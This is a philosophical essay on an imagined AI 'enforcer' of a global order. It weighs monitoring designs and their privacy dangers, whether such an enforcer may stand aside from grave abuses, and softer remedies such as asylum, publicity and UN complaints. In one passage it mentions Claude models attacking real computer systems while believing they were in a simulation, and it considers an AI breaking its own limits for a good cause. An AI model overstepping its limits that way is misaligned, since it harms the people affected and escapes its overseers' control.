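Governments already use AI against their critics. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. According to CyberScoop, an official had asked ChatGPT to review reports on a worldwide campaign to track and silence critics of the Chinese government. The Week's *China could be co-opting ChatGPT to suppress dissidents* describes an operation with apparently hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, whose members impersonated US immigration officials to warn a dissident in America that their public statements had supposedly broken the law. According to OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, the user also tried to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister.

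Much of this account rests on what one user told ChatGPT. OpenAI looked for corroboration and found online activity that matched some of the tactics (*Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, 2026). The operation still depended on a lot of human labour, and the user relied on ChatGPT mainly to edit text and keep a record of the work. A government with better AI might be able to harass many more critics with far fewer people.

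OpenAI learned of the campaign only because it could examine what its users typed. The same access lets a company read a dissident's plans as easily as a policeman's reports. But each company sees only what passes through its own systems, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that hostile groups increasingly seemed to use several companies' models. An enforcer with access to every company's systems could piece together the whole campaign, but it could also assemble a detailed picture of a dissident's life.

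### When a company has to decide whom to tell

In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged a Canadian user who had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the posts, and some urged managers to contact the police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Managers decided the posts did not meet the company's threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", so they banned the account and told nobody. Eight months later, police allege, the same person killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported.

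The company had detected the account, and the hard part was telling whether the user was describing a plan or a fantasy. Plaintiffs in later lawsuits dispute that this was the difficulty. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that they allege OpenAI's investigators had recognised a credible threat and recommended alerting the police, but the team in charge of public relations and policy overruled them. If that is true, the company understood the danger well enough and left the decision to people with a reason to avoid publicity.

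OpenAI apologised and lowered its threshold for reporting users to the police. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before the company considers a report, according to The Next Web (2026). The new rule might have led to a report in this case, but it will also lead to reports about people who write violent fiction or say terrible things when they are miserable. The public knows about the one flagged user who went on to kill, but not how many other flagged users never hurt anyone, so it's hard to say where the threshold should be.

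The Canadian police were at least a reasonable place to send a warning, but in the journalist's country the police work for the government he exposed, and a company that reported his conversations to them would be helping to jail him. An enforcer would need to send its alerts somewhere other than the local authorities and keep those authorities from finding out about them. It is a separate question whether knowing about an abuse obliges the enforcer to act.

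### A record that protects and exposes

The enforcer can't tell that a dissident is in danger without knowing that she is a dissident. It might have to record what she believes, whom she trusts, where she sleeps and how she hopes to get out. Her government would want the same information, and the better the record is at protecting her, the more harm it would do if anyone hostile to her obtained it.

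Monitoring data could reach people who would misuse it. A thief could copy it, an official could sell it, or the people who direct the enforcer could lose control to others with different aims. Before the Second World War, Dutch towns kept registers of their residents that included religion, and the clerks who compiled them meant no harm. After Germany occupied the country in 1940, the new rulers used the registers to find Jews.

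The record could also harm people even if it never leaked. If the woman who left her faith had known that a machine was listening, she might never have told a friend about her first doubts. Dissent usually begins in private, among people who aren't yet sure what they think, and total monitoring would leave them no private place to work it out. They would have to trust the enforcer's promises for the rest of their lives, with no way to check whether it kept them.

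### Watching less

Several designs would reduce this danger by giving up on seeing everything.

| Design | What it would find | What it would miss | What a leak would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching everyone | Most abuses, among millions of false alarms | Abuses it misunderstands | Nearly everything about everyone |
| Monitoring on request | Danger to people who can ask for help | Small children, and people who are too frightened or don't know they can ask | Who asked, and what they shared |
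| Narrow triggers, such as burning villages or massing gunmen | Large, violent abuses | Most abuse inside homes and prisons | Little about individuals |
| Inspecting institutions, such as prisons, courts and AI tutors | Abuses by officials and teachers | Abuse by relatives and private gangs | Prisoners' and pupils' records |

Monitoring on request would let a person turn on the enforcer's protection herself. She would choose what to share and could withdraw it later. The request would be dangerous if her family or the police discovered it, so every phone would need the same function, with nothing to show who had used it. People could also make false requests to get a rival into trouble, but an alert that starts with a request for help is much more likely to be right than one from a scan of the whole population.

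Narrow triggers help for a similar reason. Suppose the enforcer ran the same imperfect detector only in a district where houses were already burning or gunmen were gathering, and where 1 person in 100 was suffering a grave abuse. Among 100,000 residents it would raise 990 true alerts and 99 false ones, so about 91% of alerts would be right after a single check. Only the district's residents would lose some privacy, and only while the emergency lasted.

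The enforcer could also watch the powerful more closely than the people they rule. Officials have a weaker claim to secrecy about how they use their power than citizens have about their beliefs. The enforcer could inspect prisons without warning, read court judgments and test the boy's tutor by asking it about other societies, all without keeping a file on the boy.

Limits on storage would help under any of these designs. A phone could check for signs of danger locally and send nothing unless it found some. The enforcer could delete personal records after a few days but keep satellite images of places for years, since investigators at El Fasher needed weeks of images to notice that bodies had disappeared. Several independent organizations could each hold part of the decryption key for anything it kept. That would stop a thief or a single corrupt official, though perhaps not an enforcer strong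 enough to seize the other parts.

None of our five cases seems to require watching everyone. The law on judges is public, the two courts keep records, inspectors can test the tutor, and the villagers can call for help themselves. Universal monitoring would mainly help people hidden at home, such as a wife whose husband has locked her in or a girl whose parents plan to have her cut. To be sure of finding that girl, the enforcer would have to watch every family in the world. Otherwise, she would depend on a teacher, nurse or aunt to notice and ask for help on her behalf, and some girls have nobody like that.

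## Standing aside: whether an enforcer that knows and can act may refrain

Suppose the monitoring has worked. The villagers have called for help, the enforcer has confirmed that some of the gunmen are soldiers, and four days remain before the deadline. The enforcer could disable the gunmen's trucks and weapons this afternoon. If it does not, it is standing aside from an abuse that it knows about and could stop.

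### The argument against standing aside

The case for acting goes like this:

1. The enforcer knows that a grave abuse is under way or about to happen.
2. It can stop the abuse at little cost to itself and without doing comparable harm to anyone else.
3. Anyone who knows about a grave abuse and can stop it on those terms ought to do so, unless some stronger reason tells against it.
4. No stronger reason tells against it.
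5. The enforcer therefore ought to stop the abuse.

The first premise will sometimes be false, because an enforcer will miss some abuses and misread others. The second is more plausible for an AI that nobody can resist than for any army, though much depends on the means the AI chooses. If we grant both for the village, the dispute is about the duty to rescue and the reasons that might outweigh it.

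The Australian philosopher Peter Singer gives the best-known defence of such a duty in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). He imagines walking past a shallow pond where a small child is drowning. He could pull the child out and would only get his clothes muddy. Nearly everyone agrees that he ought to. Singer explains this by arguing that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant, we ought to do it. He argues that distance makes no difference, and neither does the presence of other people who could help but don't.

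Singer wrote the essay in November 1971, when millions of refugees from East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, were living in camps in India. He wanted readers to give money. A month later India sent its army into East Pakistan, and Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) uses that invasion as an example of a justified rescue.

Critics often object that Singer's principle asks too much, because there is always another child to save and someone who saved them all would have no life of their own. *The Moral Standing of States* (Walzer 1980) raises a similar worry, that a duty to fight for human rights everywhere might leave us "no time to ourselves". This objection is much weaker when the duty falls on an enforcer, which has no family or career to neglect.

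Another reply relies on the difference between doing harm and allowing it. Most people think that pushing a child into a pond is far worse than walking past a child who is already drowning. On this view, the gunmen are murderers and the enforcer is at worst a callous bystander. But walking past is still wrong when a rescue would only ruin a pair of trousers. The distinction explains why the gunmen are more to blame, but it does not show that the enforcer may stand by.

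The view that killing is worse than letting die does limit how the enforcer may act. Suppose the enforcer is 95% sure that armed men near a village are attackers, and that it can save 50 lives by firing on them. If it is wrong, nobody was in danger and it kills 10 innocent guards. On average, firing saves 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 lives and takes 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Someone who thinks killing is ten times as bad as letting die would count that 0.5 as 5, still far less than 47.5. The same person might reject a raid to free a journalist from prison, where a mistake could kill several guards and success would free one man whose life was never in danger.

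### Mill and Walzer on staying out

Mill argued in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859) that, as a general rule, a free country should not help people elsewhere who are fighting their own rulers for free institutions. He thought that people who don't value liberty enough to win it from their own rulers won't keep it for long, so liberty that foreigners give them will have "nothing real, nothing permanent". He also thought that the struggle teaches people to value liberty and to make sacrifices for it.

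Walzer builds on Mill but puts more weight on what foreigners don't know. Because they have no direct experience of another country's loyalties, resentments and past choices, they should presume that there is some "fit" between its people and its government, even when the government is a tyranny by democratic standards. The tyrant's subjects may rebel, but foreigners may not start the rebellion for them, because the people who will live with the result should decide whether to risk it.

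The philosopher David Luban disagreed, and he and Walzer argued over the case of Nicaragua. In September 1978 the Somoza dictatorship defeated an uprising by the Sandinista rebels. Luban (1980), in *Just War and Human Rights*, thought the dictatorship was already obviously illegitimate. Walzer replied that the rebels used the following months to win new allies, who made them commit to the kind of government they would set up. The rebels won in 1979. In Walzer's view, foreign troops would have cut that bargaining short, and foreigners would have picked the winners.

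Luban argues that outsiders have a duty of non-intervention only towards legitimate states. On his account, a state gets its rights from the consent of the people it rules, so a government without consent has no moral claim to protection from force. The people keep their right to create a legitimate state, so outsiders may remove the government but may not annex the country. He considers a war just if it defends basic human rights and prevents worse violations than it causes. In *The Romance of the Nation State*, a reply to Walzer, he adds that talk of a nation and its state glosses over class conflict, violence and repression.

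Charles Beitz, one of the cosmopolitans who wanted a global original position, denied that states are separate enough for their politics to be purely their own affair. Walzer answers that what happens inside a country still depends mostly on local politics, as the revolutions in Cuba and Iran showed.

This dispute is mainly about ordinary tyranny. Walzer lifts his presumption when a government massacres or enslaves its own people, and in 1980 he added the expulsion of very large numbers of them. In those cases, any state that can stop the abuse has a right to try. He hesitates to call intervention a duty because it is dangerous. Writing about a different case, foreign help for a national revolt, he says that even an honourable intervention isn't morally required, given the risks. The enforcer faces no such risks, so by Walzer's own reasoning its right to intervene seems closer to a duty.

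His emphasis also changed over the years. A Brookings article, *Necessary and Sufficient*, quotes his complaint that there have been "a lot of unjustified refusals to intervene".

### Which reasons an enforcer would weaken

The table sorts the reasons for staying out by what happens to them when the intervener is well informed and irresistible.

| Reason for staying out | Effect of a well-informed, irresistible enforcer |
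|---|---|
| Outsiders don't know the country | Much weaker on facts; unchanged on what its people ought to accept |
| Outsiders act for their own ends | Weaker only if nobody uses the enforcer for theirs |
| Intervention kills people and can start wider wars | Much weaker |
| Imposed freedom doesn't last | Changed, because the enforcer could impose it for ever |
| A people should shape its own institutions | Survives |
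| The order promised to leave societies alone | Survives, and matters more if they have disarmed |
| The intervener may be wrong about morality | Survives, and a mistake would be harder to correct |
| Nobody should live at another's mercy | Much stronger |

The 1898 American war against Spain in Cuba shows how an intervener's own aims can spoil a rescue. In Walzer's account, the Spanish army forced the rural population into fortified towns to cut off the rebels, and thousands died there. Many Americans were horrified, but some also had money in Cuban sugar or wanted control of the sea approaches to a future canal. The Cuban rebels asked for recognition, supplies and a naval blockade. The United States invaded instead, refused to recognise them, occupied the island for three years and then granted it only limited independence.

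An AI has no commercial interests to gain from intervening, but the people who direct it might. McMahan (1996), in *Intervention and Collective Self-Determination*, thinks that even a state with a good cause is almost certain to exploit its advantage. Governments are just as often too reluctant to intervene. Walzer, in *The Politics of Rescue*, complains that they consider only the costs to their own soldiers and their political standing at home, and ignore the costs to the people in danger. An AI enforcer could at least take those costs into account.

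Mill's worry about imposed freedom still applies if the enforcer never leaves. A people might rely on a machine to uphold excellent institutions for centuries and never learn to run them. But the worry is about giving people free institutions, which need citizens to run them. A villager doesn't have to learn anything to go on living after the enforcer saves him from a massacre, and Walzer drops the requirement of self-help for people facing slaughter.

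### Self-determination when force costs nothing

One of Walzer's thought experiments suits the enforcer well because it removes the harm done by using force. He imagines an Algeria whose revolution has produced a repressive religious dictatorship that subordinates women. The regime has deep roots in Algerian culture, although it has never faced a free election. Sweden could put a chemical into Algeria's water that would turn everyone who drank it into a Swedish-style social democrat, with no sense of loss. Walzer is certain that the Swedes shouldn't use it, because the Algerians' religion and politics have a value for them that foreigners may not override.

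Most readers will probably agree, but the chemical both changes the government and alters people's minds without asking them. Suppose the Swedes could instead make a cell door open whenever a guard locked it on someone jailed for her opinions. Algerians would keep their beliefs, and the regime could still preach, legislate and win people over. It is much harder to be certain that opening the doors would be wrong. The chemical example is good evidence against an enforcer that reforms people and weaker evidence against one that only blocks certain acts.

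A person's right to run her own life doesn't include a right to injure other people, and McMahan sees no reason why a community's right of self-determination should be any wider. He thinks it is absurd to describe a government harming some of its citizens as a single self harming itself.

He also doubts that everyone in a country always shares a single right of this kind. In his example, two groups, the Alphas and the Betas, are fighting for control of the same territory. The Alphas want to absorb the Betas or make them second-class citizens, while the Betas would leave the Alphas' culture alone. If outsiders helped the Betas, both groups could end up with more control over their own lives than if outsiders did nothing.

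The villagers and the gunmen certainly don't share a right to decide whether the villagers may live. The villagers have also asked for help, which some older writers thought important. Beitz (2009), in *The Moral Standing of States Revisited*, recalls that the eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel allowed a state to aid an oppressed people who asked for help, because the request showed that the unity behind their state's rights had dissolved. Walzer distrusts such requests from rebels, who may lack the popular support they claim, but people who ask not to be shot don't claim to speak for a majority.

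Self-determination counts for more when the wrong falls short of grave abuse. Here Walzer argues that a government which survives an uprising must have some support, even if it is ignorant or passive. Soldiers and police officers come from families and villages, and they won't fight long for a regime that nobody accepts. McMahan replies that the strength of each side can be an accident. In Bosnia, the Serb minority had access to weapons that the Yugoslav territorial army had left behind.

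AI could make a government's survival independent of popular support. A ruler whose police are machines doesn't need officers drawn from the population to obey him. If a minimal order allowed such forces, outsiders could infer very little from a government's fifty years in power about whether its people wanted it. Mill's test would also become unfair, because people could be willing to face any danger for their liberty and still have no chance of winning it.

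### A promise to leave societies alone

Societies might join the order on the understanding that the enforcer will only uphold the listed rules, and some might give up their armies in return. If the enforcer later intervenes over anything else, it breaks that agreement with people who can no longer defend themselves, and every other society has to wonder whether its own customs will be next.

That is a serious reason for restraint, but it doesn't justify letting the gunmen act. If the list bans grave abuse, the government behind them has broken the agreement, and the enforcer keeps its word by stopping the gunmen. Even if the list banned only aggression, the governments that signed it had no right to give away the villagers' lives. Two fathers who promise not to interfere in each other's homes don't gain permission to beat their children. And if Luban is right about legitimacy, a government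 that rules people without their consent can hardly consent on their behalf.

An AI that broke its own limits whenever it felt sure of a good cause would still be alarming. The Claude models that attacked real computer systems acted on the mistaken belief that they were in a simulation. It would be better to put grave abuse on the list from the start, so that the enforcer never has to choose between breaking its rules and allowing a massacre. The promise would then remain fully binding in cases like the journalist's, which the list may not cover.

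### Right about the facts, wrong about morality

An enforcer could know everything that happened in a country and still have bad values. Even Mill, one of the most progressive thinkers in Victorian Britain, applied his rule against intervention only to "civilized" nations. He wrote that "barbarians have no rights as a nation", except a right to treatment that would prepare them to become one. An irresistible enforcer built in 1859 with Mill's values might have upheld European rule over much of Asia and Africa, and no independence movement could have ended it.

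But many Victorian liberals were right to condemn slavery, and the enslaved condemned it too. Walzer thinks we can always assume that at least the victims of murder, slavery and mass expulsion condemn what is done to them. That fits Barry's view that some injuries are bad everywhere. An enforcer that acted only against grave abuse would be less likely to repeat Mill's mistake.

Moral uncertainty is also a problem for inaction, since standing aside may be the mistake. This uncertainty gives the enforcer a reason to prefer reversible steps. If it stops gunmen and then finds that it misunderstood a quarrel over land, a court can still redraw the boundary. If it waits and people are killed, nobody can undo the deaths. Changing what a child believes about God, however, may permanently alter who he becomes.

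### Living at the mercy of a corrector

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to fear even an enforcer that makes no mistakes. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them. A slave with a kind master may go for years without a harsh order, but he knows the master could give one at any time, so he watches the master's moods and tries to please him. Pettit calls this domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, without having to consider the interests and opinions of those affected.

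Every society would live this way under an enforcer that could correct anything at its own discretion. Even if the enforcer never acted, a parliament might drop a bill, or a congregation a ritual, for fear that the enforcer would intervene.

Standing aside does not end the enforcer's domination, because an enforcer that lets the villagers die can still do as it pleases to everyone afterward. Like Kukathas's warning about concentrated power, Pettit's argument counts against building an enforcer, or letting it choose when to act, but not against saving the village. An enforcer that may rescue or ignore people as it sees fit also dominates the villagers, because their lives depend on whether it chooses to help. The gunmen dominate them too, and Pettit cares about domination by private people as much as domination by the state.

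His remedy for state power is to bind it by law and let citizens challenge its decisions. If an enforcer were bound in the same way, published rules would require it to stop the grave abuses on the list and forbid it to correct anything else, and anyone could complain if it broke either rule. But no court could make it obey, and Walzer warns that the victims of a brutal global power would have "no place left for political refuge".

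### More than a bystander

An enforcer differs from the passer-by at Singer's pond, who has done nothing to endanger the child or keep other rescuers away. The enforcer keeps the peace partly by preventing people from fighting, and some of those people would have fought to save somebody.

India's invasion of East Pakistan in 1971 is the clearest example. That March, as Walzer recounts, Pakistan sent its army against the Bengalis of its eastern province. Officers carried lists of politicians and intellectuals to kill, but soldiers also burned, raped and murdered far more widely. The United Nations took no action when the matter came before it. India sheltered the refugees and helped the Bengali guerrillas, and in December it invaded, beat the Pakistani army in two weeks and soon left. India had selfish reasons for wanting a weaker Pakistan, but its invasion also ended the massacre. An enforcer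 that stopped every army at the border would have prevented that invasion.

An enforcer might also remove other kinds of help. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an actor trying to stabilise the world might take central control of a dangerous technology, or monitor everyone to intercept attacks in time. The same measures could stop rebels from getting weapons and allies from helping persecuted minorities, while the ruler who persecutes them would no longer have to fear invasion. Such an enforcer would be like a beach owner who has sent the other lifeguards home and locked up the boats, and so can't treat a drowning as none of his business, as a passer-by might.

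Mill gives this argument some support. He regarded any government that kept itself in power with foreign help as a foreign government, and he thought other countries could rightly oppose that help. When a Russian army helped Austria crush the Hungarian revolution in 1849, he believed, Britain would have been right to declare that it would aid the Hungarians. By his reasoning, once outside power has upset the balance between a people and its rulers, outsiders no longer have the same reason to stay out.

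But Mill wanted to keep foreign armies away from both sides, so he might not object to an enforcer that did so even-handedly. An enforcer that let the police keep their guns and seized everyone else's would not be even-handed. McMahan points out that governments already have taxes, foreign aid and control over information, and that if they could also call in foreign troops, they might suppress a just rebellion at its start. Disarming everyone but the police would have the same effect, even if the enforcer sent the government no troops.

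In his work on poverty, Pogge explains more generally how rules can make people responsible for harm. He notes in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that international rules usually let whoever seizes power in a country sell its oil and borrow money in its name. They reward coups and help dictators pay for weapons. Pogge concludes that the governments which uphold these rules violate a duty not to harm people, rather than merely failing to help, because they impose institutions that foreseeably leave many people without basic rights when a feasible alternative would not.

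A thin order that ignored grave abuse would fit this description. Nobody could opt out of it, some rulers would predictably use their new security to persecute people, and a rule against grave abuse could prevent much of the harm. Its defenders could answer that it also prevents wars, in which minorities often suffer badly, and that rulers without foreign enemies have one less excuse for repression. Persecuted people might be better off on balance, but on Pogge's account that still wouldn't excuse the deaths that a better rule could have avoided.

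### If no help would have come

The hardest test for this argument is a village that nobody would have rescued. Walzer notes that no foreign army came to stop the massacre of the Tutsi in Rwanda in 1994, although he thinks one surely should have. If our villagers' neighbours were equally indifferent, an enforcer that disarmed them would not deprive the villagers of any help they would otherwise have received.

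Part of the answer is that nobody can tell in advance which villages would have been rescued. Suppose that neighbours would have saved one threatened village in twenty. Among 100 villages of 300 people each, that is five villages and 1,500 people. The enforcer has taken a small chance of rescue from every village, and it has also freed every persecutor from the fear that someone might intervene. This answer fails if there was really no chance of rescue.

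Another answer rests on the authority the enforcer claims. A state that forbids private revenge takes on the job of protecting everybody, including people too weak to have defended themselves. It can't refuse to send the police to help an old man on the grounds that he would have lost the fight anyway. An enforcer that reserves the decisive use of force for itself seems to take on the same job.

American constitutional law is different. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), a father had beaten his four-year-old son until the boy suffered permanent brain damage. County social workers had received repeated reports of abuse but had left the boy with him. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution didn't require the county to protect the boy. It said such a duty arises when the state restrains someone's freedom to act on his own behalf, as it does with prisoners, and not merely because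 officials know he is in danger.

Even by this narrow standard, an enforcer that had disarmed the villagers would owe them protection. If it had disarmed only neighbours who would never have helped, it might owe the villagers none. Yet few people who read about that boy think the social workers behaved well. They knew what was happening and could have acted, but they had no legal duty to. Even when the claim about shared responsibility fails, the ordinary duty of easy rescue remains, and it probably obliges an enforcer to stop a massacre when it can easily do so.

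### How far the argument reaches

Every part of the argument supports the villagers. The abuse is grave, they have asked for help, and the enforcer may have removed the people who would otherwise have given it. The one apparent obstacle is that Walzer's threshold is the expulsion of very large numbers of people, and the village has only three hundred. He sets it high because he is asking when a war is justified, and a war could easily kill more than three hundred people. If the enforcer can stop the gunmen without a war, there is no reason to wait until they have expelled many more people.

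The same thought makes the journalist's case difficult. McMahan holds that a government that wrongs its citizens badly enough exceeds its right of self-determination, even if the wrong falls short of an atrocity. Such a government is often protected from intervention because a war would do more harm than it prevented. It would lose this protection against an enforcer that could free a prisoner without hurting anyone. On Walzer's view it would still be protected, because people must fight their own political battles, and he accepts that they may lose and suffer "a bloody repression".

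Walzer's view is harder to apply here than it looks, because the journalist went to prison for taking part in his country's politics. His readers can't decide what to do about a corrupt ministry if they never learn that it is corrupt, so freeing him might help his people govern themselves. But a rule that freed him would leave the enforcer to decide which prisoners everywhere are dissidents. The enforcer would soon be the world's highest criminal court, which the societies in the order believed they had ruled out when they joined. The journalist has lost less than the villagers stand to lose, and helping him would give the enforcer far more power than helping them would.

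The woman who left her faith is in a similar position. She has suffered a serious wrong, but the enforcer would have to judge custody and property cases to put it right. If the order's list protected people from losing their property for changing religion, the enforcer would owe her the savings and her share of the house, whatever it decided about custody. The woman who wants to be a judge has the weakest claim to rescue. She is safe, she can argue for a change in the law, and who may hold office is a central example of what a people decides for itself.

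The boy's case is contentious for other reasons. Mill's advice to struggle is useless to a child of twelve, and outsiders sometimes step in to protect children from their families. But McMahan notes that a parent may be within her rights even when she punishes a child too harshly, and that others may intervene only once the harshness passes a further limit. People disagree about whether an education that hides the outside world from a child passes that limit. The boy isn't in pain and hasn't asked for help, and no army would ever have invaded to change his lessons, so the enforcer probably hasn't deprived him of a rescuer.

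Walzer's example of the chemical applies to both the enforcer and the boy's elders. An enforcer that replaced the boy's tutor with one of its own choosing would be doing to him roughly what the Swedes might have done to Algeria. But his elders are already using a machine to make sure that he grows up content with their way of life and feels no sense of loss. If it is wrong to use such a chemical on a people, the elders need to explain why they may use such a tutor on a child.

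## Protection short of rule: from asylum to force

An enforcer that decides to help someone still has to choose how. It could offer the journalist a home abroad, publish the record of his trial, free him from prison, or depose the government that jailed him. The table lists seven kinds of help, roughly from the least intrusive to the most.

| Means | What an enforcer could do | Whom it helps most | How a hostile government might respond |
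|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum and resettlement | Find a willing society and arrange safe passage | The woman who left her faith | Punish relatives, or exile critics it wants to be rid of |
| An open line | Give everyone a private channel that censors can't block | The boy, and the villagers when they call for help | Punish people for using it |
| Publicity | Publish checked evidence of abuses | The journalist | Hide the evidence and silence local witnesses |
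| Individual complaint | Hear one person's case against their society | The woman who left her faith, the journalist | Ignore the ruling and punish the complainant |
| Conditions on benefits | Withhold technology or trade privileges | The journalist, perhaps the believer who wants to be a judge | Pass the cost on to the population |
| Shielding | Disable weapons or block an attack | The villagers | Switch from violence to laws, evictions and dismissals |
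| Removing rulers | Depose a government | The villagers, if their government keeps attacking | Fight, and leave nobody able to govern |

The order is only rough. Cutting off a whole country's trade can hurt far more people than disabling a dozen rifles.

### Asylum and an open line

Asylum leaves a society's laws alone, so rulers have the least reason to object to it. But they can still take revenge on the relatives of people who leave. In 2012 Chen Guangcheng, a blind Chinese legal activist, escaped from house arrest, reached the US embassy in Beijing, and was in New York within a month. Officials looking for him had broken into his nephew's home, and a court later sentenced the nephew to more than three years in prison for injuring them. An enforcer could have protected the nephew only by overruling a Chinese court in the case of a man who wasn't trying to leave.

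Some dissidents don't want asylum. In September 2025 Belarus released 52 prisoners in a deal with the United States and took them to the Lithuanian border. The opposition politician Mikola Statkevich refused to cross, and the authorities put him back in prison. The journalist might refuse too, since he was trying to inform his own country.

An open line would let him reach his readers from abroad and let the boy question someone other than his tutor. Communist governments spent heavily on jamming Western radio stations, and many people listened anyway. An enforcer could make jamming useless, but a government could still jail people for listening, and the enforcer would then have to decide whether to protect them too.

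### What publicity achieves

*Sticks and Stones* (Hafner-Burton 2008) tests whether public criticism makes governments behave better, using data on 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. Hafner-Burton counted Amnesty International's reports and press releases, articles about human rights in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and critical resolutions of the UN's human rights commission. She looked at each country's record a year later, allowing for its wealth, population, wars and earlier abuses. After criticism, governments often improved political rights, for example by holding elections, but they rarely stopped torturing or killing people, and some did more of it.

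The increases were small. On a scale from 0 to 2, a country's torture score was about 0.05 higher for each additional source that had criticised it. Hafner-Burton suggests that some leaders can change the law more easily than they can control their police. Others may hold an election to satisfy foreigners and then use violence to avoid losing it. In Zimbabwe in 2008, Robert Mugabe's supporters beat and tortured members of the opposition until its candidate, Morgan Tsvangirai, withdrew.

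Critics tend to pick governments that are already abusive, which makes it hard to tell what their criticism caused. Schmidt (2025), in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, used a lottery to get around this problem. Since 2008 every UN member has had to answer questions about its human rights record every few years, under the Universal Periodic Review. The UN drew lots to set the order for most countries, so those under review in a given year should otherwise resemble the rest.

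| Share of countries, 2008–2020 | Not under review that year | Under review |
|---|---|---|
| Granted an amnesty to political opponents | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Began trying officials for human rights abuses | 13.5% | 18.2% |
| Created a truth commission to investigate past abuses | 1.6% | 0.2% |

Governments released opponents and prosecuted their own agents, but avoided inquiries that might uncover more. Schmidt found no change in torture or political killing, and the other effects did not last beyond the year of review. The figures imply about one extra amnesty for every 50 reviews, so a review would slightly improve the journalist's chance of early release.

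Schmidt's design is much stronger than Hafner-Burton's, and it gives some reason to doubt that criticism itself caused the extra torture she found. But every country goes through the review in turn, so a campaign aimed at one government may provoke a different reaction. The effect of criticism also depends heavily on who offers it. UChicago News' *When does shaming work* explains that criticism works best from an ally, which has the most to lose by offering it, and often backfires from an adversary. Snyder (2019) warns that criticism from cultural outsiders tends to produce anger.

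Amanda Murdie and David Davis found that foreign campaigns improved conditions only where local rights groups were active or other outsiders added pressure, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming*. *Silencing Their Critics* finds that governments draw more criticism from abroad when they place a few restrictions on local groups, but less when they impose many kinds at once, because foreign campaigners no longer get the information they need.

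An enforcer would not depend on local groups for its facts, and it would have no allies to protect. It could detect if torturers moved to a secret site. But it would be a complete outsider, so the order might let it publish evidence and leave the criticism to people.

Publicity may protect others even if it does little for people already in prison. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming campaigns as a human rights tool* argues that it can deter new abuses, and that most studies miss this effect because they look at abuses already under way.

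### A right to complain

The UN Human Rights Committee, a panel of independent experts, hears complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and can rule on one person's case. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes One Hundred and Forty-Fifth* (2026) reports that 116 of the 175 states that have joined the covenant let individuals complain.

The UN Human Rights Committee nearly always rules for people whose complaints it decides on the merits, and at its last session of 2025 it found violations in 25 of 26 such cases. But winning often changes little. In 2024 the committee graded governments' responses to ten earlier rulings, and its most common grade was "not satisfactory", according to the CCPR Centre's *Yearbook 2024*.

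OpenGlobalRights' *Compliance with UN treaty body decisions* describes a study of over 1,400 rulings against governments by eight UN committees between 1979 and 2019. Governments complied with 19% to 39% of them, depending on how one counts partial compliance. The article reports compliance of 50–60% for the European human rights system and 14% for the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. Judgments of both regional courts are legally binding and the UN committees' rulings aren't, so legal status can't fully explain the differences in compliance.

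The European court can help political prisoners, but even it can't force a government to free them. In 2014 it ruled that Azerbaijan had jailed the opposition politician Ilgar Mammadov to silence him. Azerbaijan kept him in prison for another four years, then released him and eventually quashed his conviction. In 2019 the court told Turkey to release the philanthropist Osman Kavala, but in 2022 a Turkish court sentenced him to life in prison.

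Schoner (2023), in *Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies*, studied 984 complaints to the Human Rights Committee, concentrating on repressive countries. She found that governments committed fewer of the worst abuses, such as torture and killing, for a short time after the committee ruled against them. A ruling took about four years on average, which is most of the length of the journalist's sentence, and filing a complaint did not have the same effect. The improvement came mainly from cases in which a lawyer or rights group represented the victim, perhaps because such groups can publicise a ruling.

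Some of these failures come from weakness. The committee could not hold its autumn session in 2025 because the UN was short of money. Governments can also decline to take part, as the United States did that year when it opted out of its own Universal Periodic Review (Northeastern University School of Law, *United States Opts Out of Universal Periodic Review*, 2025). An enforcer could hear a complaint within days and make any government answer it.

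An enforcer could also deter reprisals, which are a serious danger because governments learn from complaints who their critics are. Algeria banned one of its oldest human rights organisations partly for sending supposedly false information to UN experts. But an enforcer that carried out every ruling by the complaints body would turn that body into a supreme court for the world.

### Turning to either authority

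The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar proposed a more limited role for an outside court in *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001). She wanted people, especially women, to be able to challenge their group's rules without having to leave it. Her scheme, which she calls transformative accommodation, works like this:

1. The group and the state divide a field such as family law into parts. One part settles who is married and who belongs to the group, and another settles who gets property and support.
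2. Neither authority controls the whole field.
3. If the authority in charge of one part fails a member, she can take that part to the other authority, on terms both have set out in advance.

Shachar expects this to improve both authorities, because each will lose cases, and influence over its members, if it treats people badly.

The scheme suits the woman who left her faith. Her society's court could rule that she is no longer a believer and that her marriage is over, while a court run by the world order divided the house and savings. The outside court could award her whatever local law gives a wife who keeps the faith. That would stop the society from punishing her for her beliefs without replacing its property law, though it would not help her if local law left every divorced wife with nothing. Custody of her children is harder to settle, because where they live strongly influences which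 faith they grow up in.

Shachar's competition would be one-sided between a society and a world order. A religious court risks losing people to the outside court, but the enforcer loses nothing if nobody uses that court. In her original scheme the state is also stronger than the group, but the group's members are citizens of that state and can vote against its government. People living under a thin order might have no such vote, so the order would have to keep the outside court independent of the enforcer and give people a way to remove bad judges.

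Many disputes can't be settled by giving each side part of what it wants. A journalist is either in prison or out of it, and a believer is either allowed to become a judge or not. People might also be afraid to use the outside court because their neighbours could treat doing so as a betrayal.

### Conditions on benefits

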